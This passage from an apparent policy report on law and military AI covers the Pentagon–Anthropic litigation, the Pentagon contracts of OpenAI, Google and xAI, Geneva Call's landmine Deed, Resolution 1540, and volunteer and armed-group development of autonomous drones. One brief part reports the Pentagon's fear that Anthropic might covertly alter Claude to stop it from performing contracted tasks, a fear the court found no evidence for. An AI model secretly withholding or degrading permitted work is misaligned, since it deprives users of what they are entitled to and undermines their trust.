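In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk of the kind the Act covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas's main reason was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

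The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions, according to Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие*. Antipov reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying the Act should not cover limits that a company states openly and without malice.

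The judges disagreed partly about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. At the hearing in Washington, Katsas was more concerned about later versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI three months later "will be totally different from the AI of today". His concern is fair if the military expects to replace its models often. But the Pentagon decides whether to install each replacement, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to sabotage anything.

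The two final rulings are mostly compatible. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, while the California judgment blocks the wider boycott and the directive to other agencies. But on free speech, the courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive. Neither ruling decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful, required Anthropic to drop its limits, or settled whether the Defense Production Act could force it to.

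On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

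For now, a supplier that wants a similar limit risks exclusion from Pentagon work. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

In July 2025, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements provide for the company and the military to exchange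 information, which suggests a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale.

The later terms for classified networks matter more here. OpenAI published part of its contract, while the terms for Google and xAI are known mainly from press reports.

- **OpenAI** announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The published text lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It adds that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves, and keep control of its own safety software.
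- **Google** reportedly agreed in April 2026 to "any lawful government purpose". The reported text says that the parties do not intend the system for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful military decisions.
- **xAI** reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February 2026. The reports mentioned no separate limit on weapons.

OpenAI's weapons clause sounds like Anthropic's, but it applies only where some other rule already requires human control, whereas Anthropic's applied whatever the law said. The Pentagon's existing directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is loosely defined, so the clause may add little. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the same customer, but the published wording gives his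 criticism some support. OpenAI's decision to keep its models in the cloud may restrict the military more than the clause does, since a drone that loses its data link cannot use them.

### How a ban would change "all lawful purposes"

A contract for "all lawful purposes" lets the customer use a model in any way that is legal at the time of use. If the United States joined a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, and Congress made using them a crime, the contract would stop permitting the Pentagon to use a model in such a weapon on the day the statute took effect, without being amended. OpenAI's weapons clause would also begin to have an effect, because the law would now require human control.

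Such a ban would have narrowed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon demanded permission for all *lawful* uses, and one of the two uses Anthropic refused would have been unlawful. The two would still have disagreed about surveillance.

OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so that a later government cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules. This should not prevent a later ban from tightening them, because the contract's general permission still covers only lawful purposes and no contract can authorise a crime.

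The inference depends on a statute that binds the military. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so a ban on what any "person" may do could bind a supplier without clearly binding the military it supplies. The American chemical weapons statute addresses this by exempting federal agencies only while their weapons await destruction. If the United States ratified a treaty but Congress passed no statute, government lawyers could rely on the *Medellín* decision to argue that the weapon remained lawful under domestic law. A contract could avoid that argument by permitting only uses consistent with the country's treaty obligations.

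If the United States never joined, the treaty would not change its contracts. But a European supplier to the Pentagon would have to refuse work that its American contract allowed if its own country had banned assistance with autonomous weapons.

A prohibited use of AI is still unlawful when it is classified, but secrecy prevents the supplier from seeing how its system is used. Anthropic, for example, could not read the military's prompts to Claude. In practice, the government's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a secret project is lawful, and they may interpret a ban very narrowly.

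Government lawyers have interpreted a legal ban narrowly before. The United States had joined the Convention against Torture and made torture abroad a crime. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA relied on this kind of advice when it waterboarded prisoners, and a company run by two psychologists who had designed the interrogation programme later received $81 million for its work. The department withdrew the advice in 2004. The psychologists settled a civil suit in 2017, and no prosecutor charged them. An AI supplier that relied on the word "lawful" could likewise do work that government lawyers had approved, then be sued over it after they withdrew their advice.

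Congressional committees, internal inspectors and employees who report violations could provide some check on secret projects. A contract could also require the Pentagon to tell the supplier's security-cleared staff how it interprets the ban.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows the deputy defence secretary to waive most of its special review requirements in cases of urgent military need, though not the legal review. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, because it is policy rather than law. A statute is harder to avoid unless Congress includes an exception. In July 2023 President Biden sent Ukraine cluster munitions that Congress had generally barred from export because too many failed to explode. He relied on a legal power to override such restrictions for vital national security interests.

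A similar waiver in a law on autonomous weapons would make the use lawful under US law, so the contract would permit it. The United States would still violate the treaty if the treaty allowed no such exception, but an "all lawful purposes" contract would give the supplier no grounds to refuse. A company that wanted its limit to still apply after a waiver would need a separate prohibition, which is what Anthropic asked for.

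"Use" has a wider meaning in an AI contract than in an arms treaty, where it means attacking with a weapon. An engineer who asks an AI model to write targeting code is using the model. If the law banned only attacks with autonomous weapons, designing them, testing them in simulation and preparing them for production would still be lawful purposes for which the Pentagon could use a model.

A ban on development would close most of this gap, because it would also make it unlawful to ask a model to help design the weapon. The verbs a treaty uses therefore affect AI suppliers even when nobody connects their models to a weapon.

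### Case C under a company's own rules

Even before a ban exists, the model supplier in case C could prohibit autonomous weapons in its usage policy. If a weapons maker violates the policy while using the model through the supplier's servers, the supplier can close its account. If the model runs on a classified military network, as Claude did, the supplier may never learn of the violation. Its main leverage is then to refuse to provide the next version, and the Pentagon distrusted that kind of leverage.

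The weapons maker could also turn to a competitor with looser terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". One company's refusal may delay a project or make it more expensive, but a ban in national law would apply to every supplier in the country.

### Who should set military policy

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that private companies should not decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a government but not an AI company's chief executive, who may change policy overnight, as Google's did. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their equipment will do. According to Lawfare, the government feared that undisclosed safeguards reflecting a company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to request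 an exception to one of its limits. No army would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. It argued that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong or unsafe, and that the people who trained the model know something about how it fails. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting. Forcing a supplier to remove its limits would also be unlikely to give the military reliable equipment if the supplier's own tests suggested that the product was unfit for the purpose.

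Both positions are sound within limits, and they are mostly compatible, because the government decides what to buy and the company decides what to sell. Anthropic's offer to help with the change of supplier would have respected both choices. The Pentagon had a weaker case when it tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work, which its own lawyers did not defend in court. The narrower exclusion from defence systems is easier to justify, although "supply chain risk" is a strange label for a company that had stated its terms openly.

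Congress could answer the Pentagon's objection without a treaty by banning the military from using autonomous weapons against people. Elected representatives would then have set the limit, and a supplier that refused to help build such weapons would be following public policy. The June text of Congress's defence bill did not include such a ban.

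## Armed groups and independent developers

Governments can pressure a company because it has premises, bank accounts and licences to lose. They have less leverage over a non-state armed group, which is an organised force that fights without being part of any state's armed forces. An independent developer, who builds or publishes military AI without a state contract, may be easy to arrest but has no licence to revoke. International law places duties directly on armed groups, even though they cannot normally join treaties, while an independent developer usually has duties only under national law.

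### The rules for civil wars

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 deal mainly with wars between states, but all four contain the same article on civil wars, known as Common Article 3. It requires "each Party to the conflict", rebels as well as the government, to treat people humanely if they are not fighting or have stopped. It prohibits murder, torture, hostage-taking and executions without a proper trial. Because every state has ratified the conventions, the article applies to civil wars everywhere.

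Additional Protocol II of 1977 adds rules, including a ban on attacking civilians, but covers fewer wars. It applies only if the government has ratified it and the rebels control enough territory to carry out sustained operations and implement the protocol. Few modern civil wars reach that threshold, according to Kleffner's *The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (2011).

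A group also needs some organisation to count as a party to a conflict. International judges look for signs such as a command structure, a headquarters, internal discipline and an ability to negotiate as a single body. A lone programmer or an online community that shares code would not qualify.

Neither Common Article 3 nor Additional Protocol II bans particular weapons, so a weapons ban that binds armed groups must come from another source, such as the CCW. In 2001 the CCW's parties amended it so that, in a civil war on the territory of a state that accepts the amendment, "each party to the conflict" must apply the prohibitions in its protocols. Later protocols may set their own scope, so negotiators could extend a protocol on autonomous weapons to rebels in a single sentence. The Mine Ban Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain no such provision and address their bans to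 states.

### Why the law binds groups that never agreed to it

Lawyers generally agree that the laws of war bind armed groups, but they disagree about why. The reason affects which rules a group must follow, and an aid worker may need a convincing explanation if a rebel commander asks why the rules apply to his group. Kleffner examines five explanations and finds weaknesses in all of them.

**Legislative jurisdiction** is the traditional explanation. A government can make law for everyone under its authority, so when it accepts a rule of war, the rule binds its rebels too. Sandesh Sivakumaran's 2006 article *Binding Armed Opposition Groups* defends this view. Its main advantage is that rebels have the same duties as the government they are fighting, whether or not they agree. Critics object that rebels would then have duties only under national law, and none at all if parliament never implemented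 the treaty. Sivakumaran and Kleffner both answer that states can create duties for people directly under international law, as they do for war crimes.

The practical objection, that rebels are unlikely to respect a rule just because their enemy signed it, is harder to answer. The National Liberation Front in Vietnam rejected treaties on this ground in the 1960s. The theory also has trouble covering foreign fighters if it is based on nationality, but not if it is based on territory.

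One argument for binding armed groups rests on customary law rather than on a treaty signed by the government they are fighting. It holds that an organised group has a limited legal personality of its own, so the customary laws of war apply to it. A UN commission of inquiry on Darfur took this position in 2005. Kleffner's main objection is that the argument is circular, because lawyers infer the group's legal personality from its duties and its duties from its legal personality. Customary law can also lag behind treaties, which would leave the government with more duties than the rebels.

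Another explanation is that an armed group that controls territory and governs it in place of the state takes on the state's duties. This may appeal to rebels who hope to form the next government, but it does not explain why the law binds a group that holds little territory, or one that would rather profit from disorder than govern.

A simpler way to apply the law to an armed group is through the duties of its individual members, since any fighter can commit a war crime. But some duties make sense only for an organisation. A single fighter can refuse to kill a prisoner but cannot set up a fair court or provide schooling for the children in a captured district.

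**Consent** means that an armed group itself accepts a rule, in a declaration or an agreement with the government. Commanders are probably more likely to follow a rule they have chosen. But if consent were the only basis for binding a group, the group could escape a treaty rule by refusing it. In a divided movement, it may also be unclear who can give consent.

Kleffner does not choose between these explanations. A court judging past crimes will probably prefer legislative jurisdiction, because it leaves the fewest gaps. An organisation trying to change a group's behaviour during a war may do better by relying on the group's consent.

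### From use to development

All five explanations were devised for conduct in war. They do not apply equally well to the development of military AI, because development can happen years before a war and far from any fighting.

| Explanation | Could it support a ban on development? |
|---|---|
| Legislative jurisdiction | Yes, because a state can legislate for a workshop as well as a battlefield, but the treaty's wording must cover more than states |
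| Custom | Not at present, because major military powers are developing these weapons and do not accept a duty to stop |
| Control of territory | In part, because a group that polices a region could close a workshop there, but few groups govern in this way |
| Individual duties | Hardly, because building a weapon is not in itself an international crime |
| Consent | Yes, if the group's pledge mentions development |

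The bans on use in the December 2025 text from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) could cover rebels, but its manufacturing clause could not. The text also said that the laws of war apply "fully to the development and use" of autonomous weapons. It made states, "parties to armed conflict" and individuals responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life cycle. But that responsibility was "in accordance with applicable international law", so rebels who built such weapons would violate the law only if another rule prohibited it.

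### The Deed of Commitment on landmines

Campaigners against landmines noticed a similar gap after 1997. Rebels laid many of the mines, but only states could join the Mine Ban Convention. Members of the campaign founded Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that asks armed groups to sign a "Deed of Commitment" instead.

The landmine Deed (Geneva Call, 2023) bans the "use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention, and transfer" of anti-personnel mines. It covers home-made devices that a victim sets off, which matters because rebels often make their own. A group that signs must destroy its mines, cooperate in clearance, order its fighters to comply and discipline those who disobey. It also accepts inspections and agrees that Geneva Call may publicise any breach.

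Signing usually follows a long period of contact. According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, a group must meet two essential conditions:

- its chain of command must be able to get orders to every level; and
- Geneva Call's staff must have direct, unimpeded access to the territory it controls.

The group cannot change the text of the Deed. Its political and military leaders sign it in the room in Geneva's city hall where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and the cantonal government keeps a copy. Legally, the Deed is a unilateral declaration by the group and does not change the group's status. This reassures governments that fear giving rebels legitimacy.

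Geneva Call monitors compliance through the group's own reports, visits to the area and information from other organisations. If it confirms a violation, it first privately asks the group's leaders to correct it. In the most serious cases it could suspend contact, report the group publicly and repudiate the Deed, but it says it has never done so. That may mean groups correct their violations, or that Geneva Call is reluctant to lose access to them. According to Geneva Call's (2023) figures for 2007, 29 signatories had cooperated with monitoring and 21 had reportedly taken steps to enforce the Deed, such as issuing orders or training fighters.

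Governments can obstruct the process. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia decided not to sign because the government would not allow verification visits, and the movement feared that it could not disprove false accusations. Konaev and Fazal (2018) point out in *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?* that Turkey has also refused Geneva Call access.

Counts of the signatories differ slightly. Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017) gives 49 armed movements by September 2017, while Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, count 50 from ten countries by the end of 2014. According to the ICRC, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines signed in 2000, during an upsurge in fighting. Geneva Call reports that another signatory, the Polisario Front in Western Sahara, has destroyed the last 2,485 mines in its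 stockpile.

Gleditsch and colleagues list 41 rebel signatories up to 2009. Only five signed after their government had joined the Mine Ban Convention. Three signed before it joined, and the other 33, including 17 in Somalia, were in countries that had still not joined. Because the governments of those 33 groups had not accepted the convention, its ban could reach the groups through their own consent but not through legislative jurisdiction.

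Geneva Call now has further Deeds on children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. It has none on autonomous weapons.

### Which groups sign, and whether it changes anything

Konaev and Fazal compared the groups that signed the landmine Deed with those that did not. Strong secessionist groups, which want their own state and have sizeable forces, were almost 60 percent more likely to sign than weak secessionists, and also more likely to sign than groups with other aims. Konaev and Fazal offer a political and a military reason. Secessionists need other governments to recognise their state, so they want to look like responsible members of the international community. Mines are also cheap and useful to the weaker side, so only a group with better weapons can easily give them up.

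*Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* (Fazal 2017) sorts rebels by their aims: to take over the government, to secede, to profit from plunder or to impose a religious order. Fazal found that secessionists were 30 percent less likely than other rebels to target civilians, and that rebels were three times as likely to target civilians if the government had done so itself. She cautions that secessionists may spare civilians mainly because those civilians are the future population of the state they want, in which case their restraint has little to do with the law.

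In *Compliant Rebels*, a study of rebel groups active between 1989 and 2009, Jo puts more weight on the search for legitimacy. She argues that groups with a political programme, close ties to local people or foreign sponsors who care about human rights are more likely to comply with international law. She contrasts El Salvador's FMLN, which mostly spared civilians and became a political party, with Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front, which massacred civilians and later won 2 percent of the vote.

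In *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, Jo and Catarina Thomson tested a similar idea by studying whether rebels let the Red Cross visit detainees. They found that in conflicts from 1991 to 2006, rebels were more likely to allow visits if they had a legal political wing, relied on local support, controlled territory or received support from abroad. Even so, most refused. Jo's book gives the share that allowed visits as 30 percent, but the count in her footnote, 47 of 251 groups, comes to about 19 percent.

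Groups may sign only pledges they already intend to keep, so these patterns do not show that signing changes behaviour. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, for example, had stopped using mines before it signed the Deed. Gleditsch and colleagues tried to separate this selection from the effect of signing by statistically modelling both the decision to sign and the decision to comply. A simple comparison showed no effect of the Deed on mine use, but once they accounted for which groups chose to sign, they found that signing made a group less likely to use mines.

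For governments, by contrast, the Mine Ban Convention's apparent effect disappeared in the published results, because the states that joined were largely those that did not use mines anyway. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, which summarises those results, adds that larger armed groups were more likely to sign.

The finding about rebels is encouraging, but it appears only in the more complex model, so it depends on that model's assumptions. Bongard and Somer's *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (2011) also concludes that the Deed can improve compliance with at least some norms, but they worked for Geneva Call.

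A similar pledge on autonomous weapons would probably attract fewer groups than the landmine Deed. Cheap drones, like mines, help the weaker side most, so weak groups would have the strongest reason to refuse. Signing the Deed can also bring help with clearing mines and caring for victims, and a pledge on software offers no obvious equivalent. Inspectors can count stored mines, but they would struggle to prove that a group had deleted a program. A pledge never to attack people with autonomous drones would be easier to monitor than one never to develop them, because attacks leave witnesses and wreckage.

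### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can order states to act against a group without the group's consent. The UN Charter requires all member states to carry out the Council's binding decisions, including states that had no vote on them. The Council used this power in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, and governments feared that terrorists would be next to buy it.

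Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This includes a terrorist group, a criminal network and a chemist working alone. It would normally exclude a contractor building weapons for its own government.

The resolution requires every state to do three things:

1. give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery;
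2. adopt and enforce laws against those activities, and against attempting, assisting or financing them; and
3. keep control of sensitive materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

Resolution 1540's definition of "means of delivery" includes unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution therefore already covers a drone built to spread nerve agent, but not one that carries an ordinary explosive, however autonomous it is.

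The duty to legislate applies even to states that never joined the treaties on these weapons. Several governments objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. The Council usually responds to a particular threat, such as an invasion, but Resolution 1540 imposed general rules on all states with no end date. The Council's fifteen members, five of them with a veto, had in effect written a treaty that bound other states without their consent. India, which was not then a member, said it would not accept externally prescribed norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Pakistan, which was a member, raised similar concerns but voted in favour.

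Supporters answered that negotiating a treaty would take years and that the states where terrorists could work most easily might never join. They could also point to Resolution 1373 of 2001, which had already required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. And Resolution 1540 leaves each state to draft its own laws.

The objection has merit, particularly since the five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and the resolution did not restrict their arsenals. But most governments have come to accept the arrangement. More than 180 have reported on their laws to the committee that oversees it, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. The quality of the laws varies widely, and the committee cannot punish a state that does little.

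### Could the Council do the same for autonomous weapons?

A binding resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A resolution banning autonomous weapons for states would almost certainly fail, because Russia and the United States resisted binding rules at the CCW in November.

A resolution confined to non-state actors would have a better chance of adoption, because the permanent members could keep their own weapons while requiring other states to keep them from rebels and terrorists. The Council took a step in this direction in August 2017, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 2370. The resolution condemned the flow of drones and drone parts to terrorist groups and restated the existing duty to stop supplying terrorists with weapons. But when the Council's counter-terrorism committee dealt with drones in more detail in 2023,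 it produced only non-binding principles.

There are at least four obstacles:

- **Civilian goods.** Few people need enriched uranium, but millions own drones and cameras. Controls as strict as those in Resolution 1540 would burden hobbyists, farmers and programmers.
- **Definitions.** Any definition of an autonomous weapon that the Council adopted for rebels could later be used against states. Russia and the United States would examine it with that in mind.
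- **Proxies.** Governments, including permanent members, sometimes arm groups in other countries' wars. They may not want a duty to keep AI out of those groups' hands.
- **Fairness.** States without advanced weapons could object that the Council was protecting a monopoly. In 2004 its members could at least point to treaties that already banned chemical and biological weapons, while no treaty bans autonomous ones.

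A narrow Security Council resolution against terrorists' use of autonomous drones seems possible, perhaps after a shocking attack. The Council is unlikely to require all states to ban private development of military AI while its permanent members cannot agree on how to define it.

### What armed groups and volunteers have built

Armed groups have used drones widely for about a decade, usually with a human pilot. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped small munitions from modified commercial drones. In July 2024 a drone launched by Yemen's Houthi movement killed a man in Tel Aviv. Long-range drones of that type generally navigate by themselves to a target that a person chose in advance.

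In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and had been used in 2020 against forces opposing Libya's internationally recognised government. Commentators often cite this as the first case of an autonomous drone attacking people, but the panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in any particular attack. The side using them was also allied with the government, so the case is weak evidence about rebels' use of autonomous weapons.

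Volunteers have gone further with software than most armed groups. Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer organisation founded in 2014, built drones and began developing Delta, a digital map that combines reports about enemy positions. The Ukrainian defence ministry later took over Delta, which now includes AI that spots military vehicles in drone video. Delta became a state system without ever having been an ordinary defence contract, so a developer that starts out independent can become a government supplier during a war.

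Private individuals have also shown that some of this work takes few resources. In March 2024 the entrepreneur Luis Wenus said that he and a colleague had taken only a few hours to build a small drone that used AI to find and chase people. They built it as a game, and it carried no explosives, but Wenus warned that others could misuse the idea. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had posted videos of a motorised rifle that used ChatGPT's technology to respond to spoken instructions.

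These examples show that an armed group would not need a state laboratory to develop drones that select and attack people unaided, though none shows a group regularly using them. If states waited for clear evidence of battlefield use before agreeing to a ban, the software would probably have spread by then.

### Case D: the volunteer

In case D, a programmer living in the home state publishes free software that lets a cheap drone recognise people and attack them without a pilot.

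If states had made the expert group's December text a binding protocol, the home state would probably have no duty to act. As in case C, software without a weapon falls outside the group's definition, and publishing a program does not in itself violate international law.

The campaign's 2019 proposal would give a different result. Software written to attack people without a pilot has no evident civilian purpose, and its description makes the author's intention plain. The home state would have to make developing it a crime. The treaty would then bind the volunteer indirectly, and working without a contract or pay would be no defence unless the statute covered only commercial work. An American statute would also have to withstand challenges based on *Bond* and *Junger v. Daley*.

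Enforcing the duty would be much harder than creating it. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department ordered the group to remove them, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies remained online. After years of litigation, the US government now requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, but this does not remove the copies already in circulation.

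The home state could still prosecute the volunteer, order websites in its territory to remove the software and ask other governments to do the same. If it did so promptly, it would probably satisfy its duty of due diligence even if copies survived abroad. It would violate that duty if it knew about the project and did nothing.

A ban would be harder to apply to a project with many contributors. Suppose that fifty people in twelve countries each improve a program that tracks moving objects, and one of them adds a function that attacks people. The others may have written nothing that a ban should cover. Prosecutors would have a reasonable case against the person who added the attack function and anyone who helped knowing what it was for. If that person lived in a state outside the treaty, a member state could do little except pursue its own residents who helped.

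Openly released AI models raise a related problem. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that determine how a model works, so anyone can download and alter a copy. Under the campaign's test, whoever adapted the model for attacks would be responsible, not the original publisher, who resembles the unwitting supplier in case C.

A publisher's licence that forbids military use may not prevent it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited this, and the company called the use unauthorised. OpenAI had been able to cut off the rifle's developer, but Meta could not switch off a downloaded copy. To prevent such uses, a government would have to regulate the model's release, for example by requiring tests beforehand. None of the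 weapons treaties discussed here would clearly require such regulation, which would affect far more civilian researchers than weapons makers.

A treaty can apply to a volunteer developer if it bans development and the developer's home state passes a clear law. The law would work best by deterring developers before they publish their software. After publication, it would be more useful against people who install the software on armed drones, because they need equipment, space and targets, which are easier to find than a file.

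### Case E: the armed group

The group in case E holds part of the home state's territory, buys civilian drones, installs the volunteer's software on them and uses them in combat.

The laws of war already bind the group. If its drones attack civilians, or if it uses drones in a place where they cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, the group violates those laws with or without a new treaty. Its commanders could face trial for war crimes.

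The treaty matters when the drones attack only government soldiers, who are normally lawful targets. If its ban on use applies to "each party to the conflict", most lawyers would hold that the group is directly bound, because the home state accepted the rule for everyone on its territory. If the ban applies only to "each State Party", as in case E, the treaty does not bind the group directly. The group could still bind itself with a pledge, and customary law might one day bind it too.

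The treaty's ban on building the drones would bind the group's members indirectly, through the home state's law. That law would add little deterrence, because the members already face long sentences for rebellion. The war may also end in an amnesty. Additional Protocol II encourages governments to grant the broadest possible amnesty when fighting stops. The ICRC and many lawyers say such amnesties exclude war crimes, but building a banned weapon would probably not be a war crime, so the group's engineers might never stand trial.

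The home state has a duty of due diligence even for territory it no longer controls. In a 2004 case about prisoners in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, the European Court of Human Rights held that Moldova had to use the diplomatic, economic and legal means in its power to protect their rights, although it did not control the region. A government in case E might similarly have to police drone imports, warn manufacturers and prosecute suppliers in the areas it does control.

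Other states have duties too. If the treaty bans assistance, a party that knowingly lets its companies supply the group would violate it.

If the rebels win and become the new government, however, their conduct during the war counts as the state's own under the International Law Commission's articles. They would inherit the treaty and might have to answer for having violated it. A group that expects to govern therefore has a reason to comply early, unlike one that lives by smuggling.

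Persuading armed groups may therefore achieve more than prosecuting their members. A group that holds territory and has a working chain of command could meet Geneva Call's conditions if Geneva Call wrote a Deed on autonomous weapons. As the Free Aceh Movement's refusal to sign showed, the home state would also have to let monitors visit the group, even if it regards the members as criminals.

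## Whether those affected see the ban as legitimate

Inspectors could not test every drone or read every programmer's code, so a ban on autonomous weapons would depend on many people obeying it when nobody was checking. Some would obey because they feared punishment, and others because they thought the ban deserved it. Diplomats and campaigners often call a rule "legitimate" without separating three questions:

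- Is the rule legally valid? The answer depends on ratification, entry into force and, for companies, a national statute.
- Does it deserve obedience? This is a moral question.
- Do the people affected believe that it deserves obedience? That belief is the rule's perceived legitimacy.

Those affected could reject a ban even if it were legally valid and morally sound. A drone manufacturer might dismiss a statute against autonomous weapons as naive because a hostile neighbour was building the same weapons. Anthropic, on the other hand, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous warfare even though no ban existed.

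The moral question has no agreed answer. Many supporters of a ban believe that machines should never decide who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes that some critics object to the growth of international law in general because they think it undermines the liberal basis of national sovereignty. Perceived legitimacy is easier to study because researchers can ask people what they believe.

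### Fair procedure and obedience

The best-known study of the subject, *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler 1990), concerns ordinary law. It reports telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and second interviews with 804 of them a year later, about their views of the police and courts, their dealings with both, and how far they obeyed the law. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply. Respondents' views of the authorities depended on whether they thought the procedures were fair, and they cared less about winning than about having neutral, honest officials who let them state their case.

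In *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book, Hamilton (1991) found the argument powerful but pointed out some limits. Only 291 people in the second round had had serious contact with the police or courts, and other causal models might fit the same data. Hamilton also suggested that the theory might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies, because people who are short of food may not be satisfied with being free to complain about it.

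Hamilton's objection applies to arms control too. A government that thinks it needs autonomous drones to survive an invasion will not give them up just because it received a fair hearing in Geneva. Fair procedure probably matters more to a company or a government with less at stake.

### Franck's four sources of legitimacy

Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, asked a similar question about states. The article *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) starts from the puzzle that most states follow international rules much of the time, although little forces them to. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, Franck answers that a rule exerts a "pull" towards compliance when states believe that the right process produced it. He identifies four qualities that strengthen this belief: determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence.

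**Determinacy** means that a rule's text is clear about what it requires. Franck compares two definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed off a country's coast. A 1958 treaty extended the shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or further if technology allowed anyone to exploit the seabed there, so the boundary could move as drilling improved. A 1982 treaty used distances and sediment thickness instead, which made the definition more complicated but much harder to stretch.

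Franck also cites Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s. The United States had reserved the right to keep "domestic" matters out of the court and to decide for itself which ones qualified. Its lawyers never used this defence, which Franck attributes to the absurdity of calling the mining of Nicaragua's harbours a domestic matter. But the United States lost the case and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The clear wording limited its lawyers' arguments more than the government's actions.

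A ban on autonomous weapons could easily be as vague as the 1958 definition. At the expert group's March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations thought the phrase too weak. Violations would also be hard to prove, since an officer who had glanced at a screen could claim to have acted in good faith.

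"Meaningful human control", the campaigners' preferred term, has a similar problem unless the treaty defines it. A ban on weapons that select and attack people without a human choosing the target would be clearer. Companies would benefit most from clear wording, because their engineers need to know what is illegal before they start work.

**Symbolic validation** means that ceremony, age or an official emblem marks a rule as part of the established order. UN peacekeepers are often too lightly armed to defend themselves, but Franck argues that their blue helmets restrain stronger forces. Diplomatic immunity gets similar support from its age. When Iranian militants seized the US embassy in 1979, neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice would consider whether the embassy's past help to the Shah's secret police might excuse the seizure.

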